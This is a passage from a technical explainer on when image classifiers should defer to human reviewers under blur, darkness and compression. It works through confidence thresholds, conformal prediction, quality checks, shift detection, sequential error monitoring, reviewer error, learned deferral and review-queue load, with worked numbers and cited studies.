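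Changing the threshold doesn't help once confidence scores no longer rank correct predictions above wrong ones, so in the thickest fog of Fauzan and Surya's test the only safe choice is to defer everything. The system also has to select the right threshold for each input. A LiDAR box includes its distance, but detecting rain requires a separate sensor or detector, whose mistakes count towards the risk. For photographs, the system would have to estimate the kind and strength of the damage from the image.

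The builder can look for a single threshold that meets the limit in every tested condition, so the system doesn't need to recognize the damage. Patel and Jung tried this for near and far objects. The common threshold never failed in either condition, although the data were not always enough to show whether it passed. At close range, it accepted fewer of the correct boxes than a threshold chosen for that range. For photographs, using a common threshold similarly means that people have to check more sharp images.

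The builder should test the same threshold in every condition. Setting a separate threshold for each condition and using the highest can fail if the error rate rises again at strict thresholds, as it did for EfficientNet-V2-XL. The guarantee also covers only the conditions tested. If none of them included a greasy lens, results from the worst tested condition are little help in predicting how the model will perform with a greasy lens.

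**Importance weighting.** This method gives a calibration image more weight if images like it are more common in use. The weight is the image's probability density in use divided by its density in the calibration set. Suppose the calibration set has 900 bright photographs and 100 dim ones, and half the photographs in use are dim. Each dim photograph then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each bright one a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. If a threshold accepts 800 bright photographs with 8 errors and 60 dim ones with 6 errors, the unweighted risk is 14/860, or 1.6%. The weighted risk is

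(8 × 0.56 + 6 × 5) / (800 × 0.56 + 60 × 5) = 4.6%

The estimate now depends heavily on 60 photographs. The 1,000 weighted images carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, and the binomial bound no longer applies directly.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists this weighting among its remedies for distribution shift. It works when dim photographs become more or less common, but not when images change from sharp to blurred. If the calibration set contains no blurred images, their density there is zero, so their weight is infinite and there are no examples to apply it to. The method also assumes that an image's chance of having a particular correct label is the same in both sets, and the densities of whole images are difficult to estimate.

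**Conformal prediction** returns a set of labels instead of one, and the system can defer whenever the set has more than one label. To build the set, the method gives each possible label a score that is high when the label fits the image poorly, such as 1 minus its softmax output. It compares that score with the scores of the correct labels on the calibration images. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, it keeps a label if the correct labels of at least 10 of those images scored as high or higher.

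The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*). A blurred image after 99 sharp ones violates this. Even when the images are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over images and is not guaranteed for each one.

A guarantee that the prediction sets contain the correct label 90% of the time also does not limit the selective risk. Suppose a method returns a single label for 500 of 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong, and its larger sets for the other 500 always contain the correct label. The method meets the guarantee, because 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the correct label, but a system that answers only when there is a single label has a selective risk of 20%.

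In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested their conformal method on images with 15 kinds of corruption. They treat this as a stress test and do not claim that its prediction sets still contain the correct label at the guaranteed rate.

Conformal methods for shifted data need the density ratio just described, the new class frequencies, or feedback on errors during use, as Octadion and colleagues note. New class frequencies help when the images include more lions and fewer leopards, which is a different change from blur. Feedback is more promising for blur, but people normally see only the deferred images. They would also have to check a sample of the images that the system answered, since the error rate that matters is the one on those images.

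Of these options, a common threshold is the easiest to defend when nobody knows the mixture in advance and the system can't identify the damage. It is practical only at severities where the classifier still works.

### The threshold in the shop example

Suppose the shop accepts at most 5% wrong answers. The builder looks for a common threshold on the 500 development photographs, using clean, underexposed, defocused and JPEG-compressed versions. The builder then fixes this threshold and runs the transfer test on the other 1,000 photographs.

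Claiming with 95% confidence that the threshold holds in all 38 degraded conditions requires δ = 0.05/38 in each. A condition then passes with 130 answers and no errors, or with 300 answers and at most four errors. The motion-blur and shrinking conditions are the most informative because the builder did not use either corruption to set the threshold.

In near darkness, a sound rule answers too few photographs for the test to determine the selective risk. The builder can instead limit wrong answers per 100 inputs, because the test still has 1,000 inputs. For example, two wrong answers in 1,000 photographs give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 at the same δ. This limit keeps the overall selective risk low only if such photographs are a small part of what customers send.

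The last test uses the real photographs, with 200 products under each of the five shooting conditions. For a single condition, 59 answers without an error are enough to show a risk below 5%. Showing a risk below 1% would take 299 error-free answers, so the builder would have to photograph more products before claiming that.

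## Adding image-quality checks and monitoring

On very dark photographs, the first two models Ferdous tested lost most of their accuracy while their confidence barely fell, so a confidence threshold gives little protection on such images. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before these photographs reach the model, but did not test this. Other researchers have tested quality checks on eye and skin photographs and in face recognition. A check on each image can only catch the faults it measures, so the builder also needs to monitor the system in use to notice when it starts to fail.

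### Measuring one photograph

Simple measures of image quality need no training. To measure sharpness, a program can compare each pixel with its neighbours and add up the squared differences. If a row of pixels jumps from 0 to 100, the second difference (left neighbour plus right neighbour minus twice the pixel) is 100 on one side of the jump and −100 on the other, so the squares add up to 20,000. If blur spreads the jump over four equal steps of 25, the sum is only 1,250. But a sharp photograph of a white plate on a white table also scores low, and noise raises the score of a blurred photograph.

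The program can check exposure by counting the pixels close to black or white. It can check compression by reading the table of divisors stored in the JPEG file, but that table describes only the last save. If one app compresses a photograph at quality 10 and another saves it again at quality 90, the file looks lightly compressed. *Reference-Free Image Quality Metric for Degradation and Reconstruction Artifacts* (2024) avoids this by training a network to estimate the quality factor from the pixels. The estimate also decreased with most other kinds of corruption, but on one set of photographs, adding a little noise raised it at first.

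Learned scores such as BRISQUE and NIMA estimate how people would rate a picture, which is a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform. *AQuA* (Paul, Drolia and colleagues, 2021) compared both scores with the confidence a classifier gave to the correct label. The rank correlation was only 0.1 for BRISQUE under motion blur, and reached about 0.5 for NIMA under compression.

Paul and colleagues trained a small network to predict how far image damage shifts a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9 on the clean photograph, but on the blurred copy gives a wrong label 0.8 and the correct one 0.1. Its highest confidence has fallen by only 0.1, while its confidence in the correct label has fallen by 0.8. The training target combines the drop for the correct label with a term for that label's rank, averaged over five classifiers, so the network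 can learn to flag damage that causes confident errors. It needs the clean original only during training, and takes 14 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

On deliberately damaged photographs of faces, this filter removed 17.6% of a recognition system's false matches and 0.55% of its correct ones. BRISQUE removed 6.1% of the false matches and almost the same share of correct ones as the filter. The test did not compare the filter with a stricter confidence threshold.

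A large vision-language model can also check image quality. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to make ten checks on each photograph, including blur, lighting and whether it shows a plant. GPT-4o sometimes gave different answers when given the same image twice. The project is training a small model to copy GPT-4o's decisions, with a target F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 88%. A high score would show that the small model matches GPT-4o's decisions, but not that the rejected photographs would have led to wrong diagnoses.

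### Setting the cut-off from accuracy

Builders often set the image-quality cut-off by human judgement. For example, *Associated factors of diabetic retinopathy by artificial intelligence evaluation of fundus images* used one specialist's grading of 58 eye photographs. For a deferral rule, the cut-off should depend on how often the model is wrong at each quality level. This error rate should count only the answers that pass the confidence threshold, because the system already defers the rest.

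Suppose the builder runs underexposed development photographs through the model and groups the answers that pass by brightness:

| Share of normal light | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/4 | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 400 | 12 | 2.9% |
| 1/64 to 1/16 | 200 | 30 | 13% |
| Below 1/64 | 60 | 90 | 60% |

Without a quality check, the selective risk is 8.3%. Rejecting everything below 1/64 reduces it to 3.3% but loses 60 right answers. Rejecting everything below 1/16 reduces it to 1.6%, but loses another 200 right answers to remove 30 more errors. The stricter threshold is still worthwhile if a deferral is a tenth as bad as an error (d = 0.1), because deferring those 230 photographs is as bad as 23 errors, while answering them produces 30. This applies Chow's rule to a group of images, deferring the group if its error rate is above d.

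The builder should then turn off the quality check and raise the confidence threshold until the system defers the same number of photographs. If the selective risk is just as low, the check adds nothing for that kind of damage. The builder should also test the final pair of thresholds on new images, because searching over two thresholds is more likely than searching over one to find settings that do well by chance. *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment* (2020) avoids separate thresholds by training a second network on both the quality score and the classifier's outputs to detect images likely to be misclassified.

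### What a quality check costs

In *Deep learning from "passive feeding" to "selective eating" of real-world data*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2020) placed a learned filter in front of three systems that look for eye disease in wide-angle photographs of the retina. Specialists had labelled training photographs as poor if, for example, more than a third of the retina was obscured. The table shows the filter's effect on one system, which looks for thinning and tears of the retina, at a hospital whose images were not used in training. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

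| Photographs | Number | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good quality | 2,643 | 2,577 | 66 | 2.5% |
| Poor quality | 317 | 207 | 110 | 35% |
| All | 2,960 | 2,784 | 176 | 5.9% |

Removing 11% of the photographs removed 63% of the errors, including 21 of the 27 missed cases. But the system had answered about two thirds of the removed photographs correctly. Some of the 110 removed errors may have had low confidence, so a confidence threshold might have caught them without the filter.

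The disease was present in 14.2% of the poor photographs and 5.9% of the good ones, possibly because eye disease makes it harder for patients to hold their gaze. Li and colleagues therefore propose taking a new photograph and referring the patient to an ophthalmologist if that one is also poor. Discarding the poor photographs would make the system look more accurate but leave out the patients who are more likely to have the disease.

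A less accurate check can reject more good photographs than poor ones. *TrueImage* (2020), a check for skin photographs that patients send to doctors, can reject about half of the poor ones while keeping about 80% of the good ones. According to *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, roughly 10% to 40% of patients' photographs are low quality. If 25% are, the check would reject about 125 poor photographs and 150 good ones out of every 1,000. *TrueImage* detected blur quite well, but poor lighting only moderately well.

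Quality checks also give different results from experts, and from each other. *The German National Cohort* compared four learned checks with the average grades of five experts on 100 eye photographs and found rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.89. In *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, software rejected 97 of 1,200 photographs, but human graders had found 77 of those good enough to grade. Borderline images are the hardest to check. *A Neural Network for Automated Image Quality Assessment of Optic Disc Photographs* describes an earlier check whose accuracy fell from 100% to 54.5% when the test included images on which the human graders had disagreed.

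Published results can hide the drawbacks of image-quality checks. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* tested software only on images that its quality models had accepted, so its accuracy figures do not cover rejected images. A builder should count every rejection as a deferral when reporting coverage.

### Detecting a shift over many images

A quality check misses damage that it doesn't measure, such as an unusual smear on the lens. If that damage lowers the model's confidence, fewer answers will pass the threshold, and the builder can detect this without labels. The method of Bar-Shalom and colleagues works as follows:

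1. Run the classifier on a large set of clean images and record a confidence value for each. They use 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs.
2. Choose ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10% to just above 90%.
3. For each target, search for a matching threshold and calculate a lower bound on its true coverage for clean images.
4. In use, collect a window of k new images and measure the coverage at each of the ten thresholds.
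5. Wherever coverage is at or below its bound, record the shortfall. Otherwise record zero.
6. Average the ten values to get V, and raise an alarm if a t-test finds V significantly above zero.

For example, if one bound is 50% and the window's coverage at that threshold is 42%, the shortfall is 0.08. If the other nine bounds hold, V is 0.008.

The bounds alone cannot control false alarms because they apply to the true coverage, not to coverage in a short window. With 49,000 clean images, as in the experiments, a bound near 50% lies less than one percentage point below the true coverage. Coverage in a window of 100 clean images typically varies by about 5 points, so nearly half of all clean windows are at or below that bound by chance. The t-test has to account for this variation, but it treats the ten closely related values from each image as independent observations. The builder should therefore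 set the alarm level using windows of other clean images.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet photographs with noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes (tiny changes designed to fool the classifier), and on two sets of unusual photographs. They did not test blur, JPEG compression or darkness. With ResNet-50 and a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of clean windows, the detector missed 84% of shifted windows when each window held 10 images, 17% when it held 50, and 0.9% when it held 1,000.

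The main competing method compares the distribution of each softmax output in the window with its distribution on the clean images. It did about as well as the coverage method for windows of 500 or more, and it can also detect changes that raise confidence. With a simulated reference set of one million images, it took 95 seconds per window, while the coverage method took less than a thousandth of a second. That difference hardly matters for a shop with a few thousand reference photographs.

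A coverage alarm does not show whether the deferral rule has failed. In the first section's example, an alarm would sound both in case A, where the rule worked, and in case C, where it failed. In case B, where the rule also failed, coverage fell by only 4 percentage points. A drop that small is within chance variation for a window of 50 images, but a window of 1,000 would probably reveal it. If damage makes a model more confident, coverage rises and the alarm does not sound.

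The detector also cannot identify which images are bad. If five photographs in a window of 50 are very dark, coverage can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Even if that drop triggers an alarm, the system will already have answered or deferred all five. A single bad photograph in a window usually won't trigger an alarm.

### Tracking errors when labels arrive later

Some systems eventually learn the correct answers, for example when a cashier scans the product. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use such labels to test whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance:

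1. Calculate an upper bound U on the error rate from labelled images collected before deployment.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. Each time new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound L on the average error rate so far.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

The bound L has to hold at all checks simultaneously. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time, so a builder who recalculates it every day will eventually get a false alarm. With the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often the builder checks.

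A simpler method divides the allowed chance of a false alarm among the checks, so each check needs more wrong answers to trigger the alarm than a single test would. Suppose the builder wants an alarm when selective risk exceeds 5%, checks after every 50 labels, and allows a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. Check number i can get a share of that chance equal to 0.05 × 6 / (π² × i²), since these shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many checks there are. At the second check, with 100 labels, the alarm then requires 12 wrong answers, while a single planned test would require 10. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, dividing the error chance in this way gave looser bounds than their own method, so it would take longer to detect a rise in risk.

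They call a shift harmful if it raises the chosen error measure by more than the tolerance, and benign otherwise. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, they tested whether the error rate of a small network trained on clean digits rose by more than 10 percentage points. Motion blur and a zigzag line drawn over the digit did not consistently raise an alarm. Moving the digit to a different position was the only change that did, although it looks the least serious to a person.

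Their model returned a set of labels for each image in CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of small corrupted photographs in ten classes, and a set without the correct label counted as an error. They set the error rate on clean images to at most 10% and allowed a rise of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. Fog did less harm when they used larger label sets.

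Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends on what the builder measures. In case A, accuracy fell sharply but selective risk hardly changed, so a test would raise an alarm if it covered all answers but not if it covered only the accepted ones. Testing only accepted answers is the right way to check that the rule is still safe, but coverage needs separate monitoring because people have to handle many more images in a case like this.

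The labels must come from a random sample of accepted answers. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers may notice only some of the errors. Suppose a shop's model answers 400 photographs a day and an employee checks 20 of the answers. Collecting 100 labels takes five days, and at a selective risk of 15%, customers receive about 300 wrong answers in that time.

A long period of good results can delay the alarm further. If the first 1,000 labels include 20 errors and the error rate then jumps to 15%, the average does not pass 5% until 300 more labels have arrived, and the lower bound passes it later still. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every label and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ labels before a false alarm.

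### A new photograph, a restored one or a retrained model

The simplest remedy is to ask for a new photograph, which can recover information that the first one lost. If the new photograph is clear, the model's confidence signal is again working under the conditions that suit it best. But in *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, patients sent further photographs of their skin on only 48 of the 109 occasions when a nurse asked for them. An app that asks while the customer is still holding the product should do better. Instructions before the first photograph can also help, according to a British study cited in *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*.

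The app should ask for a new photograph when the image fails the quality check, not when the model's confidence is low. Suppose the model does not recognize a product, and each photograph of it has a 5% chance of producing a confident wrong answer. If the customer keeps trying until the app answers, that chance rises to 14% over three independent attempts, so one retake is a sensible limit.

Restoration software instead tries to remove the blur, noise or darkness from the existing photograph. It cannot recover information that the damage has destroyed. If blur has removed a leopard's spots, software trained on sharp photographs may or may not add them back. If it produces a clean picture of a lion, that picture may pass the quality check, and the classifier may then give a confident wrong answer. Restoration can still help when the information is in the damaged photograph but the classifier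 fails to use it. The quality check should still run on the original, and the threshold should be tested again on restored images.

There is little evidence here on restoration and confidence. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) compared simple noise filters with removing poor images, and recommended removal based on recognition accuracy. On one set of object photographs, accuracy peaked at 87.5% when 64% of the images remained. Removing hard images raises accuracy on the rest without making the model better at recognizing damaged ones. The quality measure, SSIM, also compares each image with an undamaged original, which a deployed system does not have.

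Training on corrupted images changes the model itself. In a review of earlier studies, Paul and colleagues report that further training on blurred or noisy images improved accuracy on such images but could reduce it on clean ones. Another approach combined three classifiers, trained on clean, noisy and blurred images. The combination was more accurate overall than any single classifier but required more computation.

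These results concern accuracy, but higher accuracy lowers selective risk even if the confidence signal doesn't improve. If the signal passes 92% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, raising accuracy on degraded images from 60% to 80% would lower selective risk from 13% to 5%. Training could also improve the signal, because training on correctly labeled blurred lions and leopards penalizes confident wrong answers on images that fit both animals. We would need the error-detection AUROC and a new transfer test to check whether the network learns to lower its confidence on such images and whether this helps with other kinds of damage.

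### Which safeguard for which failure

| Safeguard | When it acts | Labels needed in use | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check | before each answer | none | measurable damage, even when confidence is high |
| Window-based detector | after tens to thousands of images | none | a general fall in confidence |
| Sequential test | after enough labels arrive | a random sample of accepted answers | a rise in selective risk from any cause |
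| New photograph | before the answer, if the person cooperates | none | temporary faults such as camera shake |
| Restoration | before each answer | none | damage that leaves the needed detail in the image |
| Training on corruptions | before deployment | none | poor accuracy on the kinds of damage used in training |

In the shop example, the app can check each photograph's brightness and sharpness on the phone. If the photograph fails, the app can ask once for a new one, then send the case to an employee if that fails too. Photographs that pass go to the vision-language model, which can still choose "I cannot tell". The builder can plot daily coverage and the share of rejected photographs to spot a dirty lens or a broken lamp early. Of these measures, only the daily sample of 20 accepted answers can reveal confident errors caused by damage nobody thought to test.

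## Handing the deferred images to people

A deferral rule can keep its selective risk low while users still get many wrong answers, because the people who receive the deferred images also make mistakes. The error rate that users experience is

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error on deferred images

Suppose a system answers 90% of clean images with a selective risk of 2%, and reviewers are wrong on 5% of the images they receive. The system error is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 2.3%. On dark images the rule works as intended, so coverage falls to 40% and the selective risk stays at 2%. The system error then depends mostly on how well people can read dark images.

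| Condition | Images reviewed per 1,000 | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, reviewers wrong on 5% | 100 | 18 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Dark, reviewers wrong on 5% | 600 | 8 | 30 | 3.8% |
| Dark, reviewers wrong on 25% | 600 | 8 | 150 | 15.8% |

In the last row, people make 150 of the 158 errors. Even if the model made no errors on the images it answers, the system error would still be 15%. In both dark cases, reviewers also have six times as many images to look at. Selective risk is 2% in every row, so it doesn't reflect either problem.

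Reviewers' errors also affect Chow's threshold of 1 − d, where d is the loss from a deferral. If a reviewer's time adds a loss of c and the reviewer is wrong with probability h, then d = c + h. With c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.90 for clean images (h = 0.05) and 0.70 for dark ones (h = 0.25). If its confidence is calibrated in both conditions, a model that is 0.8 confident should therefore defer on a clean image but not on a dark one.

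### When a referral reduces errors

Medical studies of deferral have often measured only the model's part of the formula. In an early example, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and tested it on 53,576 photographs. They ran each photograph through the network repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%, while referring a random 20% left it at about 87%.

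The benefit to patients depends on how accurate the doctors are, and they were not part of the experiment. Out of 100 photographs, the network alone gets about 13 wrong. When it refers 20 of them to doctors, it gets at most 8 of the remaining 80 wrong, so it would have been wrong on at least 5 of the 20. Referral therefore reduces total errors if doctors get fewer than 5 of those 20 (25%) wrong. It is less certain that they can do this when the photographs are blurred.

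### How well people read the same images

People used to recognize distorted pictures much better than neural networks did, but this advantage has shrunk. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 19 students to sort pictures into 16 categories. Each picture had one of six artificial distortions, such as a covering of geometric shapes, at one of five strengths. Across 11,400 trials, the best model did far better than the best student on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three. The students saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, so a reviewer who has time to zoom in may do better.

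These distortions are much stranger than blur or darkness. For a first estimate on more ordinary damage, a builder can use the public data behind *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026). One of the paper's two data sources, from 2021, has about 85,000 trials in which people sorted natural images, damaged to varying degrees, into 16 categories.

The effect of blur on a reviewer's accuracy can depend on what the reviewer is looking for. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared ten radiologists with neural networks on the same 720 breast X-ray exams at nine levels of blur, including none. Each radiologist read each exam once, at a random level, and the networks read every exam at every level. Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits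 that appear as white specks. For soft-tissue lesions, which cover larger areas, blur made only the networks worse, a difference that an average over both kinds of lesion would have hidden. Deferring a blurred exam is therefore more promising for a suspected soft-tissue lesion than for suspected microcalcifications.

Deferral helps least on images that people and the model both get wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected 190 magnified photographs of skin that five networks had all misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed these photographs and 80 others that all five networks had classified correctly. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the correct label was 0.61 for the photographs the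 networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified.

Image quality seems to play a smaller role in these failures than Cino and colleagues suggest when they call it a primary driver. By their own count, the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 photographs because of blur or other poor quality. Even if all 18 were among the hard photographs, they would make up less than 10% of that group. Some of the labels could also be wrong, which would make correct networks and correct dermatologists both look mistaken. The networks also got all of these photographs wrong, and a deferral rule that selects for low confidence might pick different ones.

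Another study of skin photographs, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found that most aspects of image quality had no clear association with errors by the AI or by dermatologists. Both were right more often when the case was less ambiguous. Reviewers will therefore not necessarily fail on an image that looks poor.

Reviewers can also give an answer when they should say that they can't tell. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a retina specialist judged 105 eye photographs impossible to grade. The first-level grader graded 46 of them anyway and found no retinopathy in 34 (74%). The second-level grader graded 34 of the 105 and found no retinopathy in 12 (35%). Some of these grades may have been right, but nobody could confirm them from the photographs.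 A review form therefore needs a "cannot tell" option, as a vision-language model does, and someone has to decide what happens to those cases.

### Learning when to defer

In learned deferral, a model learns to choose between its own answer and an expert's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. An ordinary confidence threshold ignores how likely the expert is to be right. If the model is 60% sure but the expert would be right only 40% of the time on such an image, the model should answer.

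To learn this rule, the network gets one output for each of the K labels and an extra output for deferring, and a softmax turns them into shares q₁, …, q_K and q_defer that add up to 1. For a training image with correct label y, the loss is

loss = −ln q_y − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × ln q_defer

The first term rewards the network for predicting the correct label, and the second for deferring when the expert was right. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, the three labels have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its probability. The four probabilities add up to 1.8, so the label outputs are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06, and the system defers because the deferral output, 0.44, is the largest. If the expert were right only half the time, the label outputs would be 0.47, 0.13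 and 0.07 and the deferral output 0.33, so the system would answer.

Learned deferral requires the expert's answers on training images. These must include degraded images, because an expert's accuracy on clean images doesn't show how much it drops on dark ones. CoDoC, a 2023 method by Dvijotham and colleagues, needs less retraining. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) describes CoDoC as tuning a range of model confidence scores and sending cases within that range to a doctor.

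### Learned deferral and thresholds on blurred eye photographs

Wundram and Baumgartner suspected that learned deferral would work less well than an uncertainty threshold on unfamiliar images. They compared the two on detecting glaucoma, which damages nerve fibres in the eye, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. They kept 10% of the photographs for testing and made copies of these with five levels of blur and five of noise.

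All seven methods used the same type of network. Two learned to defer. One trained the classifier and the deferral option together, and the other (two-stage) trained a small second network on the outputs of several classifiers. The remaining five deferred when uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Each estimated uncertainty using the softmax output, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network (which learns a range of plausible values for each weight), or SWAG (which draws several sets of weights based on those the network passed through during training).

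The table shows how well each method classified the photographs without deferral. The last two columns are for a separate set of photographs from a camera that the training data did not include.

| Method | Glaucoma found | Healthy eyes right | Glaucoma found, other camera | Healthy eyes right, other camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 53.2% | 93.8% | 4.2% | 84.6% |
| Ensemble | 49.4% | 97.6% | 4.2% | 97.4% |
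| SWAG | 70.5% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 21.4% |
| Bayesian network | 39.0% | 95.8% | 16.7% | 91.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.6% | 88.5% | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| Learned, one-stage | 64.3% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Learned, two-stage | 44.2% | 98.1% | 0% | 99.1% |

To test deferral, Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes) on the photographs the system did not defer. This accuracy should rise as the system defers more. On the ordinary test photographs, it rose with softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network but fell steadily with Monte Carlo dropout. With the two learned methods, it rose at first and then fell, beyond about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other.

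Blur had little effect on these patterns, but noise did more harm. At the middle level of noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still deferred sensibly. The two-stage method's balanced accuracy fell at every deferral rate, so it was deferring photographs that it would have classified correctly.

The two-stage method had learned to defer mostly the eyes with glaucoma. Whether this makes patients safer depends on which glaucoma cases it defers. Without deferral, the method found about 44 of every 100. If it defers those same 44, the doctor only confirms diagnoses the model would have gotten right, and the other 56 patients are still told they're healthy.

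Monte Carlo dropout did poorly here although it had worked for Leibig and colleagues. This may be because they applied dropout after every convolutional layer, while Wundram and Baumgartner applied it only near the end of the network. The diseases and datasets also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

Both approaches were hard to tune. Wundram and Baumgartner had to retrain a learned method with a different cost setting to change its deferral rate, and slight changes in that setting produced very different rates. They trained ten versions of each method and still got few results at high deferral rates. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. For some methods, a small change in the threshold made the system defer everything.

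A builder could avoid part of this problem by sorting the uncertainty values and choosing the threshold that gives the desired coverage, instead of trying evenly spaced values. But if most values lie that close together, a slight shift in the values on degraded images could still send nearly all or almost none of those images to people.

The comparison supports uncertainty thresholds over these two learned methods, but it does not test the main advantage of learned deferral. Training used a fixed penalty for deferring and no doctors' answers, so the methods could not learn which photographs doctors read well.

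The test on the other camera also stopped too early. No method classified those photographs acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner considered further study of deferral pointless. But a deferral rule matters most when classification is poor, and a sound one would have sent nearly all of those photographs to a doctor. We do not know whether any of the seven methods would have done so.

### When the review queue fills up

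A sixfold increase in deferrals can increase waiting times much more than sixfold. Suppose one reviewer takes a minute per image on average and is busy 15% of the time. In the standard queueing model, with images arriving at random and review times that vary, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy) × average review time

This gives an average wait of 11 seconds. With six times as many images, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 9 minutes. If the reviewer could handle only half of the deferred images, the queue would keep growing and the average wait would never settle.

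Someone might then let the model answer the deferred images that reviewers can't get to. In the earlier example, the system deferred 600 of 1,000 dark images and got 8 of the other 400 wrong. Suppose the model would be right on 60% of all 1,000, and so wrong on 400. It would then be wrong on 392 of the 600 deferred images, or 65%. Suppose also that reviewers are wrong on 25% of the images they see. If they review all 600, the system's error rate is 15.8%. If they can review only 300, chosen at random, and the model answers the other 300, the model gets about 196 of those wrong and the system's error rate rises to 27.9%.

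When people can review only some of the deferred images, the ones with the lowest model confidence are not always the best to send. On an all-black photograph with four answer options, a person and a model both have a 25% chance of being right, so review gains nothing. On a blurred photograph where the model has a 50% chance and a person has a 90% chance, review gains 40 percentage points. Asking for a new photograph can keep some of the images that people can't read either out of the review queue.

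Such increases have already occurred in eye screening. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review of systems in use, describes one study in which the AI classified 36% of images as ungradable, while an ophthalmologist classified only 16% that way. The AI referred 41% of images where manual diagnosis would have referred 24%, an increase of about 72%.

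Long sessions can also make reviewers less accurate. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In other words, false alarms rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy cases.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as a curve that rises briefly with practice, then falls as they review more images. One example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. For a session of 200 images, this curve gives an average reviewer error of about 4% over the 20 images deferred at 90% coverage, and about 12% over the 120 deferred at 40% coverage. Fatigue alone would then raise the system error on dark images to about 8%, even if reviewers could read them as easily as clean ones.

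Their method learns when to defer from both the image and the number of images the reviewer has already handled, and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit. Mou and colleagues instead let the deferral rule change over time. In one of their tests, the simulated reviewer's accuracy changed as a real person's had while labelling small photographs. Adapting the rule raised system accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8%. Most of the gain came from learning how the reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session, since withholding information about the reviewer's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points.

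In both studies' simulations, the reviewer's accuracy depends on time or workload but not on the image. The simulations therefore don't show how accurately a tired person would judge a dark photograph. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of each reviewer's errors to monitor staff, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

### Whose images the system defers

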